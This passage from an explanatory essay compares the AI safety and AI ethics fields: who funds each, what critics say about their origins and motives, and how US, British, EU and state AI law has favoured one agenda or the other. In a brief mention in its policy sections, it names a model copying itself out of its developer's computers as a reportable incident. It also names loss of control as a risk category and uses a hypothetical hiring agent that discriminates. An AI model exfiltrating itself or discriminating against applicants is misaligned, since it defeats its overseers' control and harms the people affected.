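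They accept that investment rose enormously, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in a year. But they think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear than that the fear prompted the investment. Executives have dominated policy in many industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. Among politicians, they cite Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported".

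Their objection about causes is the strongest, because critics have often treated two things that grew together in 2023 as if one had produced the other. But the lack of evidence for a cause does not show that there is none, and Newsom is one governor. For attention and funding, Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on Grunewald, so their agreement with him is not a second set of data. None of the four effects is a loss of grants or jobs, which an ethics researcher would notice first. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.)

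They also concede that there may be some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend time removing abusive text from the training data, which a developer worried about superintelligence might think useless. This more limited claim is hard to deny, but most evidence so far is too coarse to show such distraction.

### Who paid for AI safety

For years the largest charitable funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, an adviser to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of this had nothing to do with AI. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside estimate that AI safety received about $336 million of $2.8 billion, or 12%, between 2017 and 2024. The true figure is probably higher because,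 as *AI safety funder bulletin* notes, some of the grants are not public.

Coefficient also funds other causes, including global health and animal welfare. If it decides to give more to AI safety, the money would therefore most likely come from work such as providing malaria nets or improving chicken welfare, not from audits of hiring software. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient's advice, mostly to global health.

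The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and funds research. In 2015 it gave out about $7 million in research grants, using money from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Politico later reported that the gift had been worth about $665 million. That was its value on paper, and selling so much of the currency would push its price down. Even so, the gift made the institute one of the richest organisations in the field.

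Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI and pandemics among its main subjects. They planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Open Philanthropy invited affected applicants to ask it for help. AI safety had lost a major funder, and AI ethics gained nothing because the money no longer existed.

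### Who paid for AI ethics

AI ethics drew on different donors, mostly foundations interested in democracy, civil rights or journalism. In January 2017 several of them set up the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund with $27 million. The Omidyar Network, created by the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, promised $10 million each, and the Knight Foundation promised $5 million. The main recipients were research centres at MIT and Harvard. The first grants, made that July, totalled $7.6 million.

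Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in December 2021 with $3.7 million, including $1 million each from the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Between 2019 and 2023, the two foundations awarded a total of about $6.8 million to DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and another small group, AI for the People. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI more than four times that total in a single grant in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit.

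The promises have since become much larger. On 1 November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, said they would give more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, but did not say by when. In October 2025 ten foundations, six of them from the earlier group, launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years.

If Humanity AI's funders pay in full, they will give $100 million a year, more than twice the average of $42 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety between 2017 and 2024. The comparison overstates funding for AI ethics, because Humanity AI also covers education, the arts and the future of work, so only part of the money will go to research on the harm AI systems do. Spending on AI safety had also been growing, so the average understates spending in the later years.

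*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) criticizes recent pledges, including Humanity AI, more harshly, arguing that they pay for awareness of the problem and not for verification of the systems. According to the paper, the major institutions that fund AI in poorer countries together spend an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year, but none yet requires independent evaluation as a condition of its grants. An auditor in the tradition of *Gender Shades* could therefore find no funder for an audit, even when hundreds of millions of dollars are announced for responsible AI.

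The figures that people quote in these arguments are not all of the same kind:

| Money | Field | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017–2024 | Safety | About $336 million | Grants, in an outside estimate |
| Buterin's gift, 2021 | Mostly safety | About $665 million | The value on paper of a gift received |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Safety and other causes | About $160 million | Commitments, some never paid |
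| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, 2017 | Ethics | $27 million | A pledge |
| Ford and MacArthur to three groups, 2019–2023 | Ethics | About $6.8 million | Grants |
| Ten foundations, 2023 | Ethics | Over $200 million | A pledge with no date |
| Humanity AI, 2025 | Ethics and wider social effects | $500 million | A pledge over five years |

AI ethics is the richer field when measured by total pledges, but AI safety is richer when measured by total grants. Grants are the better guide to the past. Those in the table are not a full account of either field, since they cover one funder of AI safety and three recipients in AI ethics.

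### Company and government money

The two fields are more likely to compete where they depend on the same funder, and companies have funded both. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each promised $10 million for university research on fairness in AI, and Facebook promised $7.5 million for an institute of AI ethics in Munich. In October 2023 four leading developers and several donors announced more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund. Two months later OpenAI launched $10 million in "superalignment" grants with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

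Bo and colleagues give OpenAI's grants and a British government programme, the Alignment Project, as examples of funding that went mainly to technical work on alignment. They want funders to allow for the higher cost of research with human participants, which many questions in AI ethics require. A funder that offers everyone the same modest sum will tend to attract projects that need only a computer, even if it has no preference between the fields.

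Companies spend far more on their own staff than on grants, but they seldom publish what each team costs. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) instead studied OpenAI's public language and found that "ethics" was gradually absorbed into "safety" and "alignment". It argues that an emphasis on safety favours technical and compliance staff over people with a wider range of values. This is the best evidence of one field displacing the other inside a company, but it only shows a change in language. OpenAI also dissolved its superalignment team, and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team while hurrying to release products. In those cases, both fields seem to have lost out to product development rather than to each other.

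### The fellows in Congress

The sharpest dispute about money and attention concerned a few desks in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices, government departments and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards remote catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda. In December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in the Senate, through a scientific society. (What each side concluded about the funders' motives is a separate quarrel.)

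This is the most plausible case of a fixed pool. A senator has a small staff, few of whom know much about AI, and will probably listen to an expert who costs the office nothing. If that expert spends the week on bioweapons, nobody may work on biased tenant screening. But without a fellow, the office might have done no work on AI at all, in which case the fellow diverted no attention from other AI issues. The reporting established who paid the fellows, which the public had good reason to know, but not whether the fellows distracted the offices. That would require comparing what those offices worked on before and after the fellows arrived, or comparing them with similar offices that had none.

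### Did any funder switch sides?

There is no well-documented case of a funder cutting its grants to one field to pay for the other. Ford's grants to two AI ethics groups rose, which counts against the distraction claim. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year), and in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on some of these increases before the burst of attention to extinction risk.

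Some funders have supported both sides. The Packard Foundation contributed to the companies' AI Safety Fund in October 2023 and joined the $200 million pledge a week later. Coefficient, which funds AI safety, has added a programme on more immediate concerns. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient's call for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The call offers $10 million to $30 million for research and policy, not for building AI tools. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the money came out of the budget for AI safety.

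A donor new to the subject would be harder to spot. Someone who first heard of AI's dangers through the pause letter and has since funded only alignment research might have funded audits if they had read *Gender Shades* first. They might also have given the money to a cause unrelated to AI.

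## What does each side say about the other's origins and motives?

Critics of the fellows in Congress worried less about the salaries than about why funders paid them. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) suggested that the funders wanted AI policies that favour Silicon Valley. Both communities have faced similar accusations, which tend to conflate claims about an idea's origin, its supporters' motives, and its effects.

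A warning can be true whatever its origin, motive or effect. Suppose a man who sells smoke alarms tells a family that their wiring is dangerous. He took the line from a sales manual and wants their money, and they buy an alarm. The wiring may still be dangerous, so the family should ask an electrician. If no electrician can inspect it, the salesman's motive matters more, because the family has only his word. Much of the public case for extinction risk has the same problem, because it relies on the opinions of people who build AI.

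### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the best-known claim about origins in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any mental task, became a dominant goal in AI through seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell "TESCREAL". Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds with technology, and the Extropians were an early and very optimistic group of them. Singularitarians expect machines cleverer than people to transform the world, and modern cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. Rationalists belong to the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

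Parts of this history are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to an Extropian mailing list in which he called Black people less intelligent than white people. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* says that effective altruists owe much of their interest in AI to the rationalists, and that the two groups overlap heavily in members and ideas.

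The link to eugenics is weakest for effective altruism. The Standard traces that movement to Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance does not reduce our duty to help people, and to GiveWell, which two financial professionals founded in 2007 to compare charities. Neither was about breeding better humans. Other critics reject the bundle as a whole. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes objected that some of the seven philosophies contradict each other.

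Gebru and Torres's thesis is narrower than some of its critics suppose. Globaia's digest of the paper notes that not everyone associated with the movements holds all these views, and that many people working on AI are unaware of the connection. The thesis also isn't meant to explain every fear of machines. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned, without relying on effective altruism or longtermism, that machines would come closer to dominating us as they became more capable.

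Even a perfect account of where AI safety's ideas came from would not settle whether AI could kill everyone. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered correlation and regression. ProPublica used regression to analyse COMPAS, and Galton's views on race do not make its results wrong.

An idea's origin can still suggest where to look for mistakes. Silva and Oduro, who accept the thesis, say that the movements rely on eugenicist ideas of IQ. If the argument for superintelligence works only when every mind can be ranked on a single scale, it has a serious weakness, regardless of who invented the scale. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection on technical grounds, arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary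 sense of the word, and that his argument requires nothing more. Häggström's version of the argument doesn't need a single scale either, because it refers only to the abilities that would help a machine take over.

Torres's claim about effects is harder to dismiss. Torres predicts that people in AI safety will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström used to find it absurd to group them with the accelerationists, but he now concedes there are signs of it. The heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement and carried on racing, and until about 2022 many people in AI safety avoided talking about slowing down for fear of sounding like Luddites. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted by the Hindustan Times, says that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so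 that people who understood the dangers would control the technology. They probably sped up AI development by adding competitors. Others with the same fears have done the opposite of what Torres predicts. Robert O'Callahan, for example, resigned from Google in 2026 because he was helping to design chips that would make AI faster and cheaper.

### A culture as well as a field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at how AI safety's ideas spread. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* they describe an epistemic culture, meaning the habits by which a group decides what it knows. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and describe four ways in which members developed these ideas and passed them on:

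- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

In announcing a talk by Ahmed, Princeton CITP says that members of this culture now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. It argues that outsiders need to understand the culture to evaluate its claims, because the culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

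Knowing a community's origins is most useful for judging its forecasts. Suppose ten researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Their agreement is some evidence for that figure if they worked separately, but if they learned about the subject on the same forum and got their jobs through the same advisers, they may be repeating one estimate ten times. That estimate could still be right, but the nine repetitions would add little support for it.

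A group can also become cut off from useful criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual community outside the universities, researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Ahmed and colleagues did not examine parallel communities in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, which has its own conferences, reviewers and foundations. AI safety's funding has also changed since they wrote. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes and programmes joined a field that previously had one main donor.

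### Marketing and regulatory capture

Gebru and Marx accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to sell their products. Warning that a machine might end the world does make it sound powerful, which could attract customers.

But anyone who thinks the warnings are marketing has to explain why companies issue them when they can do so much harm to business. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, pointed out in September 2026 that politicians were responding to the warnings with calls for hearings and pauses, just when Anthropic and OpenAI needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. That month OpenAI also scrapped plans to release its latest model because the model had appeared too dangerous in testing. A company might exaggerate a danger to sell a product, but it gains much less if it then withholds the product. A weaker version of the theory could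 still be true, in which a company expects its reputation for caution to help it later.

Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning to talk about it. If the companies were running a campaign, they would want their staff to join in. This is a good reply about employees, but it hardly applies to chief executives, who can speak when they like. Whistleblowers may also have motives of their own. Big Technology notes that speaking out can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and advocacy jobs, but adds that this does not invalidate their warnings.

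The charge of regulatory capture is partly about effects. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a newsletter article from the political right, claims that Amodei wants a cartel, protected by rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Rules can have that effect. If a compulsory audit costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion will barely notice, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million will spend half its revenue on it. An exemption for small companies would remove much of the large company's advantage. These effects are the same whether the law's sponsor sincerely fears a catastrophe or is a cynic, so reading the bill is more useful than guessing at Amodei's motives.

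The industry is also divided over regulation. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes an industry-funded political group that is spending millions against candidates who regulated AI companies or tried to. Anthropic has funded a rival group that supports safeguards. Regulatory capture might describe Anthropic's strategy, but it can't explain why others in the industry are paying to stop the rules.

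### What people in AI safety say about ethicists

One theory in AI safety about its critics is that ethicists deny what AI can do. The prediction record favours AI safety on this point. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had once thought it ludicrous to expect AGI by 2047. The commenter now thought the AI safety community had been right about AI's progress, but said that the field's effect on the risk was a different debate. People outside AI ethics doubt AI's abilities too. Alexander, for example, accuses Pinker of finding further progress implausible at each new version of GPT.

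A second theory is that ethicists avoid the central argument. Häggström says that they rarely explain why existential risk from AI is negligible, and that their explanations tend to fall apart on inspection. His example is his own public debate with the ethicist Virginia Dignum in October 2023. He reasons that people with good arguments would use them, and so looks for psychological causes:

- Ethicists often open their talks by ruling out science fiction, and the habit may have persuaded them that AI safety is silly.
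- Those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a threat that kills everyone equally.
- Longtermist arguments about people millions of years from now may have made an urgent danger seem remote.

Häggström calls this the most speculative part of his essay. It has the same weakness as the TESCREAL thesis, because explaining why opponents believe something does not show that they are wrong. Some ethicists may also think that the burden of proof lies with people who predict a catastrophe. Others do engage, as Melanie Mitchell did in the 2023 debate with Bengio and Tegmark. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise longtermism but take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch, which published their paper, shares effective altruists' wish to use evidence to do good.

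A third suspicion is that ethicists complain about AI safety taking all the attention because they want to protect their own field. Some probably do, as people in most fields do when a rival gets the headlines. But a researcher with a career to protect can still be right that biased software is being neglected.

Häggström's claim that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from ethicists rests on his reading and conversations, without a count. It is plausible for explicit demands, but a person can also belittle a subject without asking anyone to drop it. Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark's answer in 2023 to a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance, that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". People whom prime ministers already consult also have less need to ask others to be quiet. (In research papers the usual problem is silence, since most do not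 engage with the other field at all.)

One of Häggström's examples is a quotation from Hinton, who told Rolling Stone that superintelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In the same sentence, Hinton granted that both were already happening and called for urgent action on them. Gebru and Torres left out that concession, an omission Häggström considers malicious. Silva and Oduro also left it out in 2026. The full sentence still ranks superintelligence above bias and discrimination, which is what the critics object to, but the shortened version makes Hinton sound indifferent to those harms.

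### Sankar and the attack on effective altruism

In 2026 some of the harshest attacks on AI safety came from people who also oppose AI ethics. Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In an essay for The Free Press, summarised by The Free Press Journal, he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI from ordinary Americans. He told Fox News that the movement was a "doomsday cult" that had been predicting the end of humanity "since before AI was a thing", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that on X he compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, saying that in both an enlightened few claim special knowledge of the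 future and restrict everyone else for their own good.

The Trump administration made similar attacks. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and in a memo the White House accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

Sankar's point about dates is weak. People often predict a danger before the technology exists, and according to The Economist, many recent accidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists had described on their blogs years earlier. His worry about a self-appointed elite is more serious, because a handful of executives and researchers have a lot of influence over AI. But the public also supports slowing down. Zvi cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development,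 though voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Sankar also has a motive, since Palantir makes money when governments adopt AI quickly, but that doesn't make him wrong either.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* tries to document a plot by tracing the jobs, donations and forum accounts of people behind *Pacing the Frontier* and the Hugging Face investigation. Many of the ties are real, and readers should know about them, but they show only that people in a small field know each other and share funders, not that they planned the campaign together. The article also wrongly names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) instead accuses industry insiders and political groups of promoting the story that AI safety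 is a paid influence campaign. Johnston concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

Effective altruists have mostly replied by describing their other work. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, says that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates that the money will save over 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists do not care about people, but these donations are no evidence that they are right about AI. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them in good faith.

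### Is AI ethics censorship?

The Trump administration also accuses AI ethics of being political. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only systems that prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. That December, David Sacks called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling" (Smith, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*).

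Critics of "woke AI" have at least one good example. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google's attempt to make the pictures more diverse had made them historically false.

Smith replies that researchers can measure bias, and cites the health-care program that underestimated the needs of Black patients. Correcting that program would make it better at finding sick people, so it is wrong to call the change ideological. COMPAS is a harder case because a court has to choose between two incompatible kinds of fairness, and an instruction to be objective doesn't determine which one.

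## Whose concerns have shaped AI law and policy since 2022?

The order against "woke AI" was one of many government decisions since 2022 about which dangers of AI to address. Some protect people from discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. They serve a rights-based agenda, which people in AI ethics have mostly supported. Others aim to prevent mass-casualty misuse of the most capable models or loss of human control over them. They serve a catastrophic-risk agenda, which people in AI safety have mostly supported. A few serve both agendas.

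### The White House under Biden

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, who had co-written the paper on the abstraction traps, worked on it as White House officials. The Blueprint listed five things people should be able to expect: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, an explanation when a program affects a decision about them, and the option of dealing with a human instead. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) notes that it emphasized assessing risks before a system is used and monitoring the system afterwards. The Blueprint was almost entirely rights-based and was not binding.

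President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, addressed both agendas in separate parts. It required developers of frontier models to report to the government, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the reports had to include safety test results. Other parts directed officials to publish guidance against discrimination in hiring by federal contractors and in tenant screening.

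Companies had to obey the reporting rule, while the order's sections on discrimination mostly produced advice. But employers and landlords were already subject to civil rights law, whereas no law covered the training of a dangerous model, so the order was less tilted towards catastrophic risk than it appears. A March 2024 memo to federal agencies came closer to joining the two agendas by requiring precautions, such as testing and human oversight, for any government AI that affected people's rights or safety.

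### What Trump removed and what he kept

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, setting back both agendas. Officials no longer had instructions to produce the guidance on hiring and housing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warned that the revocation might also permanently stall a Commerce Department plan to make developers report on their models and computing power.

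In March, Wired reported that NIST, the government's standards agency, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The rights-based agenda also lost ground through an order that had little to do with AI. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, which covers policies that fall harder on one group even if nobody meant them to. The 80% rule that fairness researchers turned into a formula is a test for disparate impact. Most of the bias that auditors have found in software is unintended, so the order weakened a law that their findings could have helped to enforce.

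In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration kept a voluntary version of the catastrophic-risk agenda but rejected the rights-based one. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also called for research on how to control AI systems, and for CAISI to test frontier models for threats to national security. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that the plan set tasks for federal agencies but no binding duties for companies.

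It later went slightly further. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, describes an executive order that asks frontier companies to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. She does not treat this as a distraction from ethics, but she says that testing a model so quickly takes a great deal of public expertise, which the government lacks, and she wants an independent public body to do it.

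### Bletchley and the British institute

Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 put catastrophic risk at the centre of international AI policy. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned fairness, bias and privacy but concentrated on "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models. AI ethics had a small place in the institute's first plan, which listed "societal impacts" as one of four priorities for testing.

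At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Three days later the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious security threats, such as the use of AI to help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also kept its research on loss of control, and that July it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers.

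Here one agenda clearly gave way to the other inside a public body, but it is much less clear that people in AI safety caused the change. The government had its own reasons, since it wanted growth from AI and good relations with an American administration that disliked talk of bias. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies with the most powerful models, but it then put off the bill. People in AI safety got a well-funded laboratory from the British government, but no law requiring companies to act on the laboratory's findings.

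### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act is the only major law that imposes extensive duties under both agendas. *It's complicated* (2025) calls it a mix of product safety regulation and fundamental rights protection. The Act forbids a few practices outright, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include programs used in hiring, education, lending and policing. According to *Position* (2025), a developer of such a system must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and take measures against them. A company selling the warehouse's hiring agent in Europe would have to do this.

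*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission's first draft of the Act did not include duties for general-purpose models, and that the Council and the Parliament proposed adding them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

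In the same negotiations, the Parliament strengthened the rights-based part of the law by obtaining a requirement that public bodies and some companies assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Legislators could make the law longer, so they added provisions on catastrophic risk without removing those on rights.

### Discrimination in the code of practice

The two agendas did compete over the code of practice, which had to explain the general-purpose rules. The code contains a short list of risks that companies must always assess. In the first draft, of November 2024, that list included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*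 (2025) that the Act itself names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models.

The argument was about one phrase in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Read narrowly, this covers help with designing a biological weapon, which only a very capable model can give, but not bias, because a small, old model can be just as biased as a new one. But the definition also covers risks to fundamental rights and mentions a model's reach, and a biased model that reaches millions of people can do harm on a scale that an obscure one can't. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls it a conceptual error for the definition to tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

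CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, answered two practical arguments for the change. The first was that the draft followed companies' existing safety policies, and the signatories replied that these were inadequate because many left out bias. The second was that discrimination arises in the finished product, so the product's builder should deal with it. The signatories replied that the Act also makes model developers responsible.

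They were right about this, as an example from hiring shows. If a thousand employers build screening tools on the same language model, and the model scores applicants with Turkish names slightly lower, each employer sees only its own applicants and may have too few to notice. The model's developer can test for this by running the same application under different names a million times.

The letter is also a documented case of joint action. It demanded that discrimination have equal standing with loss of control, and people worried about loss of control signed it. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children online, as well as The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work on the governance of advanced AI.

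They got about half of what they wanted. According to CSET's summary, the final code of July 2025 requires companies always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination. A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can stop there if it concludes that the risk is not systemic.

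The code's reporting rules serve both agendas. A developer has five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers, and 15 days to report a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies can choose which chapters of the code to sign. Musk's xAI signed the one on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

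### The European delay of 2026

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, separated the timetables for the two sets of duties. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems in employment, education, credit and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028. The general-purpose rules had applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

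A worker unfairly rejected by a program in December 2026 therefore cannot yet rely on the high-risk duties, though European discrimination and privacy law still apply. A frontier model developer can already be fined for failing to assess a cyberattack risk.

The delay came about because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and the Commission was under pressure to cut the cost of regulation. The duties also affect far more companies, including ordinary employers and banks, than the few that develop frontier models. These reasons suggest that the delay was not simply a victory for one agenda.

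The Omnibus also addressed some rights-based concerns. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that, from 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. To check whether a program treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor needs data on people's ethnicity, which European law generally restricts.

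### Colorado gives up its duty of care

In May 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious American law against algorithmic discrimination. Companies using AI for important decisions would have had to assess its effects, set up a programme to manage the risks and tell the people concerned, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI and the Justice Department sued. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, before any court had decided whether the law was valid, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

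Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that it removes the earlier law's duty of care, risk programme and impact assessments. Companies must instead give people notice before using such a program and an explanation after a decision against them. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he had been "a little bit ahead" of his time with the first.

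In the warehouse example, the first law would have required the company to check its hiring agent for discrimination. Under the second, a rejected Black woman would learn that an agent had assessed her and something about why she was rejected. She would not learn that the agent had invited only 5 of 100 Black women, because only the company has the table showing this.

Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* is more hopeful, arguing that businesses will probably keep up the old precautions because they remain liable for discrimination and can no longer shift that liability by contract. Companies that expect to be sued may well do so, but people are unlikely to sue over a pattern of discrimination they cannot see.

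Illinois kept a simpler rule. Since 1 January 2026, its civil rights law has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on a protected group, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for one. The law does not require an audit, but it covers unintended discrimination, which the federal government no longer wants to pursue.

### California and New York regulate the frontier

Efforts to regulate catastrophic risk met a similar setback in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty attacks and other very costly harm, be able to shut a model down, and submit to yearly outside audits. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered models based on their size,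 regardless of whether anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. An AI ethics researcher could have made the same objection, but Newsom did not replace the safety bill with a law protecting rights.

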